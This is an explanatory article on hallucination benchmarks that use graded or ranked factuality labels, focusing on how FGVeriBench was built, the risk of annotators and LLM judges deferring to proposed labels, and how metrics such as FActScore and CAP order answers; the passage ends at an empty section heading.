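# Hallucination benchmarks with ranked answers: how graded factuality labels are made and what they measure

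## From right-or-wrong labels to graded ones

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a large language model that is false or unsupported. Researchers measure hallucination with benchmarks, which are sets of questions and labeled answers. Most hallucination benchmarks label an answer either right or wrong, but a newer kind uses graded labels, which have more than two ordered levels of factual accuracy. The central example here is FGVeriBench, which has three answers for each question and labels them by rank, from most to least factual. *DiVA* (Huang, Yang and Arase, 2026) introduced it to test verifiers, the systems that judge or score the factual accuracy of a text.

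A verifier can be a small classifier that outputs a number, a pipeline that searches the web before giving a verdict, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to label, score or rank answers. Benchmark makers also use LLM judges to produce the labels. These judges can compare each answer with a reference answer, the short answer that a question-answering dataset stores as correct, but a verifier under test normally doesn't have access to it. Reference answers can be out of date or too narrow, so whether an answer agrees with one doesn't always show whether it is true.

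Not everybody uses "hallucination" this broadly. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) counts both claims that contradict known facts and claims that nobody can verify. One of its examples credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, and another says that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it was given. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false but consistent with the training data, so *HalluLens* would class it as a factuality error, not a hallucination. The distinction matters to people who train models because the two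 faults need different fixes. A benchmark that compares answers with a stored reference cannot distinguish them, and the broad sense is the one that suits graded labels.

### Four labels for the same three answers

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "In what year did the Suez Canal open?", with the reference answer 1869. One model answers "1869", another gives "1868", and a third answers that the canal opened in 1902, after a British engineer named Harold Pym dug it in eleven months. There are four common ways to label these answers.

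| Label | "1869" | "1868" | "1902, dug by Harold Pym" | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | correct | incorrect | incorrect | any difference between wrong answers |
| Ordered class | correct | intermediate | incorrect | differences inside a class |
| Rank within the question | 1 | 2 | 3 | how far apart the answers are, and whether the best one is true |
| Numeric score, 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | the reason for the number |

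Binary labels are easy to assign and to average into an accuracy figure, but they don't distinguish an error of one year from the answer "Harold Pym."

Ordered classes separate those two answers, and a class should mean the same thing on every question, but only if annotators keep the boundaries consistent. Someone has to decide whether answers such as 1868 and 1859 count as intermediate, and whatever the decision, two answers of different quality will sometimes get the same class.

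A strict rank allows no ties and avoids disputes over where one grade ends and the next begins, but it doesn't show how accurate an answer is in absolute terms. If a second fabrication replaced the correct answer in the example, "1868" would move up to rank 1 despite being false. The top answer to one question can therefore be worse than the second answer to another. A strict rank also doesn't show how much adjacent answers differ in accuracy, since 1868 is one place from both 1869 and Harold Pym.

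In principle, the numeric score contains the other three kinds of label. Sorting the scores gives a ranking, and cutting them at one or more thresholds gives classes or a binary label, but none of these can be converted back into scores. However, an annotator must have grounds for writing 0.7 where a colleague would write 0.4, and people do not necessarily use the whole scale. When Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) had crowdworkers rate news summaries from 1 to 5 in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, many summaries in one of their two datasets got a 4 or a 5. A five-point scale used this way records little more than a binary one.

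### The binary benchmarks

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions written to elicit popular falsehoods, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" Its headline results are percentages of true answers, 58% for the best model tested and 94% for a human participant.

Those percentages came from much finer grading. The three researchers graded the answers themselves, assigning each answer one of 13 labels, among them "mostly true", "qualified truth" and "mixed true/false". Each label had a fixed score between 0 and 1, and answers scoring 0.5 or above counted as true. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this cutoff discards detail, but they wanted consistency. It does make the verdicts somewhat more consistent, because graders who waver between "true", "mostly true" and "qualified truth" reach the same verdict whichever they pick.

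Their appendix shows that models with nearly equal binary results can have very different average scores. GPT-3, with a prompt that told it to be careful, gave true answers 58.1% of the time, and its average score before thresholding was 0.586. The smallest version of another model, UnifiedQA, reached 58.0% with an average score of only 0.408. Even if every failing answer from UnifiedQA had scored zero, its passing answers could not have averaged more than about 0.70. Many of them probably scored 0.5, the score for a reply with no truth value, such as "No" to a question about why veins look blue. Lin and colleagues suggest reading the scores as the probability that a statement is true, and "I have no comment" gets a full 1.0, so the scores don't measure how bad an error is.

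In the same paper, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to label answers true or false, a forerunner of today's LLM judges. They report that it agreed with the human verdict on 90 to 96% of answers in validation. It did worse on long answers, qualified answers, and answers that mixed truth with falsehood, which are also the answers that a two-way label fits worst.

Two years later, *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) scaled up the binary design to 35,000 samples. ChatGPT generated the wrong answers for 30,000 of them. Given a question and its right answer, it produced a plausible wrong one, for example by changing "U.S. Highway 60" to "U.S. Highway 70". It did this twice, using two styles of prompt, and then selected the wrong answer that looked closer to the truth. The model under test is given either the right answer or the selected wrong one and is asked whether it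 contains a hallucination. ChatGPT itself got 62.59% of the question-answering items right, compared with about 50% for guessing. Selecting between the two wrong answers required a judgement of degree, but the final label does not record it.

The other 5,000 samples are real ChatGPT responses. Three people labeled whether each one contained a hallucination, yes or no, and the majority said yes for 977 of them, or 19.5%. Li and colleagues had kept only the queries on which ChatGPT's repeated answers differed most from one another, so that figure describes hard cases.

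Bang and colleagues call TruthfulQA saturated because its questions are now in training data. They also found reference answers that are wrong or out of date, including one on cannabis law in Asia that became outdated when Thailand decriminalized the drug for a time. Most later papers use the multiple-choice version, which takes the option the model rates most probable as its answer. Bang and colleagues found that for Llama 3.1 405B, more than 200 items scored as wrong this way, about a quarter of the test, could have been right. For example, when asked what "WIKI" stands for, the Llama models explained that the word comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki", while the reference answer is that it does not stand for anything. The scoring problem affects only the multiple-choice version, not the original human grading. Wrong reference answers are also a problem for graded labels, because adding levels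 does not help if the top-ranked answer is wrong.

Binary labels are still in use. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, scores HaluEval as the percentage of items that a model classifies correctly, and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses average accuracy over four tasks as its main score.

### Two senses of "fine-grained"

One way to make binary labels less crude was to apply them to smaller pieces of text. *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) divides model responses into segments and labels the factuality of each one, adding error types and links to references, so a reader can see where in a response the mistake is. It also extends this labeling from world knowledge to mathematics and reasoning.

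Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, cut smaller still. They break a long text into atomic facts, short statements that carry one piece of information each, and check every one against a source such as Wikipedia. For a response $y$ with the set of atomic facts $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

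where the bracket is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it does not. A model's FActScore is the average over the prompts it agrees to answer. On biographies, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Min and colleagues illustrate the gain with two biographies that score 66.7% and 10.0%. A stricter rule, under which one unsupported fact sinks the whole text, would give both of them zero.

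The score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is a graded label for a long text. But each atomic fact in the text still gets a yes or a no, and all facts count equally, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as an invented murder conviction. Min and colleagues chose this deliberately. Earlier work had used a "partial support" label for whole sentences, but they thought its definition was subjective and likely to lower agreement between annotators, so they shrank the unit until a yes or no seemed beyond dispute. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source reimplementation, keeps the same assumptions. *VeriFact* (2025) adds recall, the share of the reference facts that a response covers, because a model can raise its share of supported facts by saying less.

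FGVeriBench's labels are fine-grained in a different sense. Each label grades one whole answer, usually a short one, on a scale with more than two levels. Counting true claims does not help much with such answers. "1868" contains one atomic fact, which is false, so it scores 0. The Harold Pym answer contains several, all false, and it also scores 0. "The Suez Canal, which runs through Egypt and joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea, opened in 1868" scores two out of three, although it answers the question no better than "1868" alone. Crediting side facts is reasonable for a biography, where they are part of what the reader asked for, but for a question with a single answer it mostly rewards padding. Huang, Yang and Arase treat long texts as a separate task and test their verifier on them in a separate experiment, where they first split each response into claims.

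### Choosing between answers

FGVeriBench was motivated by the concern that binary labels treat a minor error and a fabrication alike, which limits their use for fine-grained evaluation and for preference optimization, where a model is trained on pairs of answers with one marked as better. Degrees of factuality also matter in best-of-N selection, where a verifier picks one of N answers generated by a model.

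People wanted to choose between outputs well before chatbots. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) studied machine-written news summaries, which could contain errors such as a claim that Prince George, then a toddler, was due to give birth. It tested whether inference models, which estimate whether one sentence follows from another, could rank correct summaries above incorrect ones. On 373 pairs of correct and incorrect summary sentences, the best model ranked the incorrect sentence higher 32.4% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and 16.1% for human judges. The researchers also used a model to reorder whole summaries for 100 news articles, and the share of articles with an incorrect summary on top rose from 26% to 29%. The top summary improved for 11 articles and got worse for 14, so the safest reading is that reordering made no difference.

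Falke and colleagues needed only binary labels for this, because every pair had a right member and a wrong one. Binary labels cannot order two right answers or two wrong ones. If *k* of the *n* answers to a question are correct, binary labels order *k*(*n* − *k*) pairs, while a full ranking orders all *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Huang, Yang and Arase use 16 candidates per question in their selection experiment. With two correct answers among 16, binary labels order 28 of the 120 pairs. With none correct, they order no pairs, so the question adds nothing to training, and a test cannot penalize a verifier for ranking one wrong answer, Harold Pym, above another, 1868.

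A classifier trained on right-or-wrong labels can still rank answers by their estimated probability of being correct. This works well enough when it is uncertain which answer is right, but badly when all the candidates are clearly wrong, because well-calibrated probabilities are then all close to zero, even if some answers are much more wrong than others.

The complaint also slightly overstates how binary earlier labels were, given the 13 labels behind TruthfulQA. It is about severity, meaning how bad an error is on a scale that holds across questions, which a ranking can't measure. FGVeriBench records only how three answers rank against each other. That order is enough for picking the best of several answers, though the old binary label was also enough when one of the candidates was correct and the verifier could find it.

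## How FGVeriBench was built

Huang, Yang and Arase built FGVeriBench in five steps, and language models did most of the labeling:

1. The researchers took questions from six older question-answering datasets and kept those with a single unambiguous answer.
2. Several language models answered each question, which produced a pool of candidate answers.
3. A proprietary LLM judge sorted the pool into three classes: Correct, Intermediate and Incorrect.
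4. The researchers sampled one answer from each class, so that every question has three answers in order.
5. An LLM and three graduate students checked the order.

This produced 1,679 questions and 5,037 answers. The paper doesn't name the judge, print the labeling prompts or report how many items failed the final check, details that anyone repeating the work would need. Its submission history lists only one version, from January 7, 2026, so no revision has added them.

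### The questions

| Dataset | Type | Where its questions come from | Questions in FGVeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | single-hop | real Google searches | 203 |
| TriviaQA | single-hop | trivia enthusiasts | 372 |
| PopQA | single-hop | templates filled with facts from Wikidata, many about obscure subjects | 365 |
| HotpotQA | multi-hop | crowdworkers reading pairs of Wikipedia articles | 287 |
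| Musique | multi-hop | chains of single-hop questions | 154 |
| 2Wiki | multi-hop | templates filled with facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata | 298 |

A single-hop question needs one fact, like the year the Suez Canal opened. A multi-hop question needs several, each depending on the one before. One Musique question asks for the famous bridge in the city where the composer of the opera *La costanza trionfante degl'amori e de gl'odii* was born. A model has to identify the composer as Vivaldi, his birthplace as Venice, and the bridge as the Rialto. It can get any of these steps wrong, or stop early and answer "Venice". Multi-hop questions therefore allow more kinds of partly right answers, which is useful because the benchmark needs a middling answer to every question. Of its 1,679 questions, 739 are multi-hop.

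The answers are mostly short. Their average length ranges from 14 to 21 depending on the dataset, presumably in words or tokens, though the paper doesn't give the unit. Individual answers vary much more, and the samples printed in the paper range from one word to 43.

The researchers filtered out ambiguous questions because ranking answers requires agreement on the right one. If people dispute the right answer, they will dispute the order too. This filter excludes contested history, most advice and any question with several good answers, even though grades between right and wrong would be useful in these areas.

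Some doubtful questions also passed the filter. The Bridge of Sighs, another famous bridge in Venice, would fit the Vivaldi question reasonably well but would not match the label. A question from Natural Questions asks for the Roman god of the underworld "also called orcus or pluto", so it already contains two names for the god. The paper uses both questions as case studies, so they are probably not the worst in the set.

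An alternative is to write new questions that are easy to grade. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) did this for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, and two independent trainers determined each reference answer. FGVeriBench takes its reference answers from existing datasets, most of them several years old, so an answer may be outdated even if the question is unambiguous. Filtering for ambiguity won't catch that. Reusing old questions takes much less work, though, and it gave Huang, Yang and Arase multi-hop questions, which SimpleQA doesn't aim to provide.

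### From a pool of answers to three

Taking wrong answers from several models' ordinary attempts probably makes the test harder than planting errors. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models (models that score answers, usually to guide training), compared wrong answers from ordinary attempts with wrong answers from models told to make subtle factual errors. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers came from ordinary attempts. HaluEval, which had ChatGPT write wrong answers on request, may therefore have been easier than it looks.

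The final order follows directly from the judge's three classes, but the paper doesn't define "Intermediate". The closest it comes is a line in an appendix, which says that second-ranked answers show moderate factuality and third-ranked ones contain severe factual errors. A prompt for DiVA, the verifier that the same researchers built and tested on FGVeriBench, also lists "intermediate" as a possible verdict, alongside "correct" and "incorrect", but doesn't define it.

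Other researchers have defined their middle label in writing. In *SMILE* (2025), a study of automatic metrics for question answering, annotators labeled answers as clearly incorrect, unclear or clearly correct. "Unclear" meant that the annotator could not confirm the answer from the reference. Under the instructions, an answer of "person" where the reference was "man" counted as unclear, and a correct answer with extra, possibly false information still counted as clearly correct. That last rule can let a hallucination pass, but readers can see the rule and object to it.

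*Invent a Dataset* (2026) published a rule for ranking several models' responses to a medical question from best to worst. Its judge saw the responses together and had to place any with a factual error below every factually correct one, however good it was otherwise. The FGVeriBench paper doesn't make clear whether its judge followed a similar rule, so a correct answer with a false aside could have been labeled Correct or Intermediate.

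Once the judge had sorted the pool, the researchers took one answer per class. This guarantees a spread of quality and rules out ties. Three answers drawn at random would rarely do the same. Suppose that half of a large pool is correct, a quarter intermediate and a quarter incorrect. The chance that three random answers include one of each is

$$3! \times 0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$$

so about four triples in five would contain at least two answers from the same class.

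Each question in FGVeriBench needs both a correct and an incorrect answer, so the benchmark leaves out the easiest questions, which every model in the pool got right, and the hardest, which none got right. The equal split between classes is also artificial, so nobody can use the benchmark to estimate how often models hallucinate.

Sampling this way also makes the comparisons easier than many that a verifier would face in practice. Each question gives three pairs of answers, and the two answers in a pair always come from different classes. A verifier therefore never has to order two intermediate answers, such as 1868 and 1859 for the Suez Canal. Pairs from the same class are common in best-of-N selection. With 16 candidates split 6, 5 and 5 among the three classes, 35 of the 120 possible pairs fall within a class, and the number grows as the split becomes less even.

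The design avoids ranking a false answer first, because the top answer comes from the Correct class and so should be true on every question. The ranks are ordered classes, so they depend on how consistently the judge drew the boundaries between them. Huang, Yang and Arase also made a binary version of the benchmark, in which people marked answers correct or incorrect. They call this straightforward, since every question has a reference answer. People had to mark each intermediate answer as one or the other, and a count of how many they marked correct would reveal much about what the intermediate class contains.

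DiVA was trained on pairs of answers from a nearly identical pipeline, with labels from an LLM judge. This may give it an advantage over verifiers trained in other ways. If the judge tended to place refusals in the middle class, for example, DiVA could learn to do the same and get credit for it on the test. Its results are still useful, but some of its lead could come from matching the judge's tendencies.

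### Confirming a ranking or producing one

The graduate students started with three answers that had already been ranked. Their job was to confirm or reject that order, not to rank the answers themselves.

Three answers can be ranked in six orders, so three people ranking at random would all choose the same order once in 36 times. Unanimous agreement between people who rank independently is therefore decent evidence that they see a real difference. But if each person is shown a proposed order and accepts it 90% of the time, because it seems plausible and there are many more to check, all three will accept it about 73% of the time, even if it is wrong. The 64.8% agreement that Huang, Yang and Arase report is hard to interpret without knowing how much the proposed order influenced people.

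People who review a machine's output tend to shift their judgments toward it. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, studied annotators who mark up the grammar of sentences by correcting a parser's output. Their annotations were worse than ones made from scratch, and evaluating parsers against them overstated the parsers' accuracy.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect with language models. They recruited 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations in two US cities. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about health and vaccine decisions in New York, each labeled by five people. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when working without seeing them, and 81 to 87% when the labels were shown as suggestions, depending on how the interface displayed them. The share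 of GPT-4's labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so the suggestions also made the annotators look more reliable.

The suggestions then inflated GPT-4's score when it was evaluated. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Those people were also no faster than the people who worked alone.

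These results don't transfer directly to FGVeriBench. Whether a remark about vaccines expresses "mistrust" is a matter of interpretation, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do. A graduate student who has a reference answer should notice if "1902" is ranked above "1869". The risk of deferring to the judge is greater at the edges of the Intermediate class, where annotators have less to check against and the judge's choice will often look reasonable.

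There is also good evidence for having people review AI verdicts rather than label from scratch. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims in AI-written research reports from their own fields. Hidden among the claims were 143 with known answers, most of them containing planted errors. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts from successively stronger AI agents, they got 90.9% right.

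The first round of review raised accuracy to about 80%. On 22.4% of the hidden claims, a specialist who had been wrong switched to the agent's correct verdict. On another 16.1%, the specialist had been right and the agent wrong, and the specialist switched to the wrong verdict about one time in six. On 11.2%, both had been wrong, and review corrected none of these shared errors.

It probably helped that the specialists gave their own verdicts before seeing the agent's, and that the agent had to supply evidence and a rationale they could examine. A reviewer given only a ranking of three answers would have much less to check. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what short texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, also has annotators decide on their labels before they see the model's output. Even at that stage, the model found examples that people had overlooked.

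FGVeriBench also has an LLM check the order, but this check may not be fully independent, because LLM judges can also be influenced by what they are shown. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that judges' verdicts moved toward earlier scores or labels included in a task's background information. On one set of industry data, a wrong label in the background blocked 48% of the corrections that judges would otherwise have made and flipped about 10% of their correct verdicts. If the checking model in FGVeriBench saw the proposed order, some of its approvals will be weak evidence that the order is correct.

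*RewardBench 2* avoided this problem with a simple check by a second model. GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate, and the researchers combined them into sets of four. Claude Sonnet 3.7 then picked the most accurate answer in each set. The researchers discarded the sets where the two models disagreed, which were around 30% of the total. That is a lot of disagreement over a choice between one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. Putting three answers in order, with an undefined class in the middle, should cause more disagreement.

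The obvious remedy for FGVeriBench is to shuffle the answers to a few hundred of its questions and have people rank them without seeing the existing order. This would take a few days and show how many of the labels people would have produced on their own.

### The claim to be first

In their conclusion, Huang, Yang and Arase call FGVeriBench the first benchmark dedicated to fine-grained factuality verification. This is wrong if read broadly, because the paper cites *FactLens* (2025), a benchmark with "fine-grained fact verification" in its title. But *FactLens* uses the term in the other sense, to mean checking the parts of a claim separately.

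People were grading answers on an ordered scale even earlier, seven years before FGVeriBench. *A Question-Entailment Approach to Question Answering* (2019) used a four-level scale from LiveQA, a shared evaluation for question-answering systems: correct and complete, correct but incomplete, incorrect but related, and incorrect. A doctor, a medical librarian and a medical informatics researcher graded answers to health questions from scratch on this scale, without knowing which system had found each answer. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) had five crowdworkers grade each answer on four levels of completeness, but it recorded correctness separately.

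Neither of these sets was made for testing verifiers, and both mix accuracy with completeness or leave accuracy ungraded. FActScore is a closer precedent. Its data contains three long responses to each question, each with a factuality score, so the responses can be ranked by score. Huang, Yang and Arase use this ranking in their own paper to test how well DiVA orders long texts. A ranking test for verifiers was therefore available in 2023, even if nobody had presented it as one.

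FGVeriBench seems to be the first sizable set of short, model-written answers ranked in strict order of factuality that researchers built specifically to test verifiers.

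## What makes one answer more factual than another

Huang, Yang and Arase rank answers from most to least factual, but they don't define "more factual". The best evidence of what they mean is the four rankings that their paper prints, which look like this in shortened form:

| Question | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What nationality is Alice Delamar's father? | American | "I don't have information on Alice Delamar." | French |
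| In *The King's Speech*, who played the man who was king of England in 1950? | Colin Firth, in one sentence | Colin Firth, in two long sentences | George VI |
| What is the famous bridge in the city where Vivaldi was born? | Ponte di Rialto | Venice | Ponte Vecchio |
| Which Roman god of the underworld is also called Orcus or Pluto? | Dis Pater | Pluto | Hades |

The order of the Alice Delamar answers depends on both truth and informativeness. "French" comes last because it is false. The middle answer is an abstention, in which the model declines to answer or says it doesn't know. Like "American", it makes no false statement about anyone's nationality, but "American" ranks higher because it tells the asker what they wanted to know.

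Both of the top *King's Speech* answers are correct. The wordy one names Colin Firth twice and identifies the right king, but it includes a "However" that sounds like a correction and isn't one. Its only factual error is setting the film in the 1930s, when the story begins in 1925. The judge may have ranked it lower for that small error, but more likely disliked the rambling, in which case the ranking reflects style rather than factuality. Many people would call the two answers equal, but FGVeriBench doesn't allow ties.

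"Pluto" is also true. When Huang, Yang and Arase ran DiVA on this question, it retrieved pages that treat Pluto, Orcus and Dis Pater as names for one god. But the question already contains the name Pluto, so repeating it adds nothing, and the order here reflects how informative the answers are. "Hades" comes last because it is less precise, being the god's Greek name.

"Venice" and "George VI" are both correct steps toward an answer, from a model that stopped halfway. A model has to know that George VI was king in 1950 before it can say who played him. Yet "George VI" was ranked last. The judge apparently classed "Venice" as Intermediate and "George VI" as Incorrect.

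Judges can easily be inconsistent in this way, because a bare name becomes a claim only when someone combines it with the question. Both answers are false as complete statements, since the bridge's name isn't Venice and George VI didn't play himself, but both are true as steps in a chain of reasoning. Either reading is defensible if the judge applies it consistently.

These four rankings show that answers reach the middle rank for very different reasons. Even a perfect verifier would have no grounds for ranking "Dis Pater" above "Pluto" if it checked only truth. Four rankings out of 1,679 can't show how common each case is, although Huang, Yang and Arase call the Delamar and *King's Speech* examples representative and say they demonstrate a strict factuality hierarchy.

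### An order with written rules

The alternative is to write the order down. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, define eight classes by how an answer relates to the reference answer. Take their example request, "Name three cities in Europe", and suppose that the reference answer is "Paris, Rome, Vienna":

| Place | Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
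| 1 (tie) | Exact | identical to the reference | Paris, Rome, Vienna |
| 1 (tie) | Equivalent | same meaning in other words | Rome, Vienna and the French capital |
| 1 (tie) | Alternative-correct | different, but also correct | Madrid, Oslo, Prague |
| 4 | Overinclusive-valid | correct, with a true addition | Paris, Rome and Vienna, all of them capitals |
| 5 | Partial | only part of the required information | Paris and Rome |
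| 6 | Overinclusive-invalid | correct, with a false addition | Paris, Rome, Vienna and Cairo |
| 7 | Invalid | wrong | Cairo, Lima, Tokyo |
| 8 | Contradictory | contradicts the reference or the question's premise | Europe has no cities |

Partial answers rank above correct answers with a false addition because Yotkova and colleagues think leaving something out is generally better than introducing a falsehood. Their example supports this, because someone who asks for three cities and gets two can see that one is missing, while someone who also gets Cairo has to know already that it is in Africa to notice the error.

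The rule is less convincing for a question with a single short answer. Asked when the Suez Canal opened, one model might answer "the 1860s" and another "1869, after eleven months of digging". The digging took ten years, so the second answer ranks lower, but anyone who only needs the year would prefer it.

Other researchers have made the opposite choice. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026), a set of 827 questions in Arabic, uses the term "partial hallucination" for a response that answers the main question but adds fabricated facts, and counts such responses as non-hallucinated. The instructions for SMILE were similarly lenient about false additions.

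Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge that their order is a design choice and say users can rearrange neighboring classes to suit an application. They also acknowledge that their scheme gives each answer only one label, even though an answer can have several faults. "Paris, Rome and Cairo", for instance, is both incomplete and partly false. Despite such gaps, a reader who disagrees with the rules can see which one to change.

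### Testing metrics against the order

Yotkova and colleagues used the eight classes to build CAP-Correctness, a dataset of 8,827 answers to questions from three multiple-choice collections. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote the answers by following an instruction for each class, such as adding one short piece of incorrect information. The classes are therefore almost equal in size.

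Real answers are spread less evenly across the eight classes. Annotators also sorted 2,997 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-8B, and found only 29 correct answers with a false addition. The models had been asked for short, exam-style answers, which probably kept this number low.

The dataset is for testing automatic metrics, which are programs that score an answer by comparing it with the reference. The main test is monotonicity, meaning a metric's average score should be higher for each class than for any class below it. The eight classes form 28 pairs, but three pairs at the top are ties, which leaves 25 to check.

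The researchers also propose their own metric, Context-Aware Precision (CAP). A small language model first combines the question with each answer to form a statement, which settles how to read a bare name like "Venice". A second model then estimates whether one statement entails another, contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning neither. CAP compares the reference statement $g$ with the statement under test $p$ in both directions:

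$$D(x \to y) = P_{\text{entailment}}(x \to y) + 0.3\,P_{\text{neutral}}(x \to y)$$

$$\text{CAP} = 0.85\,D(g \to p) + 0.15\,D(p \to g)$$

The table compares CAP with five older metrics. BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR measure shared words, BERTScore compares numerical representations of the text, and COMET is a model trained to score translations. Pairwise accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, so guessing gives about 50%.

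| Metric | Pairwise accuracy, all classes | Class pairs in the wrong order, out of 25 | Pairwise accuracy, true addition above partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 51.6% | 14 | 51.4% |
| ROUGE-L | 55.4% | 12 | 27.4% |
| METEOR | 53.7% | 12 | 70.7% |
| BERTScore | 56.2% | 11 | 32.0% |
| COMET | 61.1% | 9 | 26.9% |
| CAP | 77.7% | 4 | 16.3% |

CAP is clearly the best overall, although the comparison doesn't include an LLM judge, which is what most benchmark makers would now use. It is also the worst at placing a correct answer with a true addition above a partial one, and its formula explains why. Imagine an inference model that is always certain. The reference entails a partial answer, but a partial answer is neutral about the rest of the reference, so it scores

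$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 0.3 = 0.895$$

An answer with a true addition entails the reference, but the reference is neutral about the addition, so it scores

$$0.85 \times 0.3 + 0.15 \times 1 = 0.405$$

On answers that people had labeled, the actual averages were 0.78 for partial answers and 0.50 for true additions. In the idealized case, weighting the two directions equally would give both kinds of answer 0.65. In the researchers' own tuning runs, the unequal weights improved overall pairwise accuracy by less than one percentage point over equal weights.

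Alternative answers score even lower. "Madrid, Oslo, Prague" neither follows from "Paris, Rome, Vienna" nor implies it, so in the idealized case it scores 0.3. The real average for this class was 0.32, lower than the 0.38 for correct answers with a false addition. CAP judges answers only against the reference, so it can't tell whether a statement the reference doesn't mention is true or false.

### Supported by the reference, or true

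LLM judges can make the same mistake. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two criteria that benchmark makers often confuse. Reference faithfulness requires the reference to support everything in the answer. Factual correctness requires the claims in the answer to be true. For an answer $a$ that makes the set of claims $C_a$, and a set of reference answers $R$, their two definitions of a hallucination amount to

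$$h_{\text{faithfulness}} = \max_{c \in C_a} \mathbf{1}[\,R \text{ does not support } c\,]$$

$$h_{\text{correctness}} = \max_{c \in C_a} \mathbf{1}[\,R \text{ contradicts } c, \text{ or } c \text{ is specific, checkable and false}\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not, and a result of 1 means that the answer is a hallucination. Under faithfulness, one unsupported claim is enough to make an answer a hallucination. Under factual correctness, a claim must either contradict the reference or be a specific, checkable claim that is false.

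If the question is the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" passes under both faithfulness and factual correctness, and "Lyon" fails under both. "Paris, founded in 1887" also fails under both because the date is false, even though the main answer is correct. The two criteria differ on "Paris, which lies on the Seine". The reference doesn't mention the river, so the answer is a hallucination under faithfulness, but it is true, so it passes under factual correctness.

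Valjakka and colleagues had three small models each answer 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. One person labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness, consulting outside sources when the reference wasn't enough, and a second person labeled 300 of them as a check. The first annotator found hallucinations in 38 to 51% of answers, depending on the model, and accepted about 499 of the 900.

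Seven LLM judges then labeled the same answers under different prompts. The faithfulness prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The factual-correctness prompt explained that a detail missing from the reference is not necessarily wrong. The two strongest judges responded very differently:

| Judge | Prompt | Accepted by the annotator, flagged by the judge | Flagged by the annotator, accepted by the judge |
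|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | faithfulness | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | factual correctness | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | faithfulness | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | factual correctness | 54 | 58 |

Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged about three quarters of the answers that the annotator had accepted. It flagged 297 of the 300 answers from the model Mistral-7B. Changing the prompt eliminated most of these disagreements. With another judge, GPT-5-mini, the researchers varied the prompt's criterion and layout separately, and only the criterion made a detectable difference.

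GPT-5.4 was arguably following its prompt, which said to treat anything unsupported as a hallucination. Claude Opus 4.7 may have agreed better with the annotator because it followed that instruction less literally. Valjakka and colleagues don't identify the cause, and they note that these judgments are errors only if the goal is factual correctness. Faithfulness may be the right criterion for a document summary, where the reader wants only what the document supports.

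Another experiment tested whether the extra details caused the false alarms. The researchers removed elaborations from answers that a judge had labeled under the faithfulness prompt, and the share of acceptable answers that the judge flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. True elaborations therefore explain more than half of the false alarms.

A judge that sorts answers into three classes could make the same mistake by putting a correct but elaborate answer in the middle class. The wordy *King's Speech* answer may be an example, since the reference is "Colin Firth" and the answer adds a date, a king and a remark about the question. Confirming this would require the labeling prompt.

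Even the factual-correctness formula counts an answer that contradicts the reference as a hallucination, whether or not the reference is right. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had annotators fact-check answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, two of FGVeriBench's sources, without seeing the references. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect by comparison with a reference were correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct were incorrect. If FGVeriBench's judge made similar errors, some of the benchmark's lower-ranked answers are true.

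### The case for a single scale

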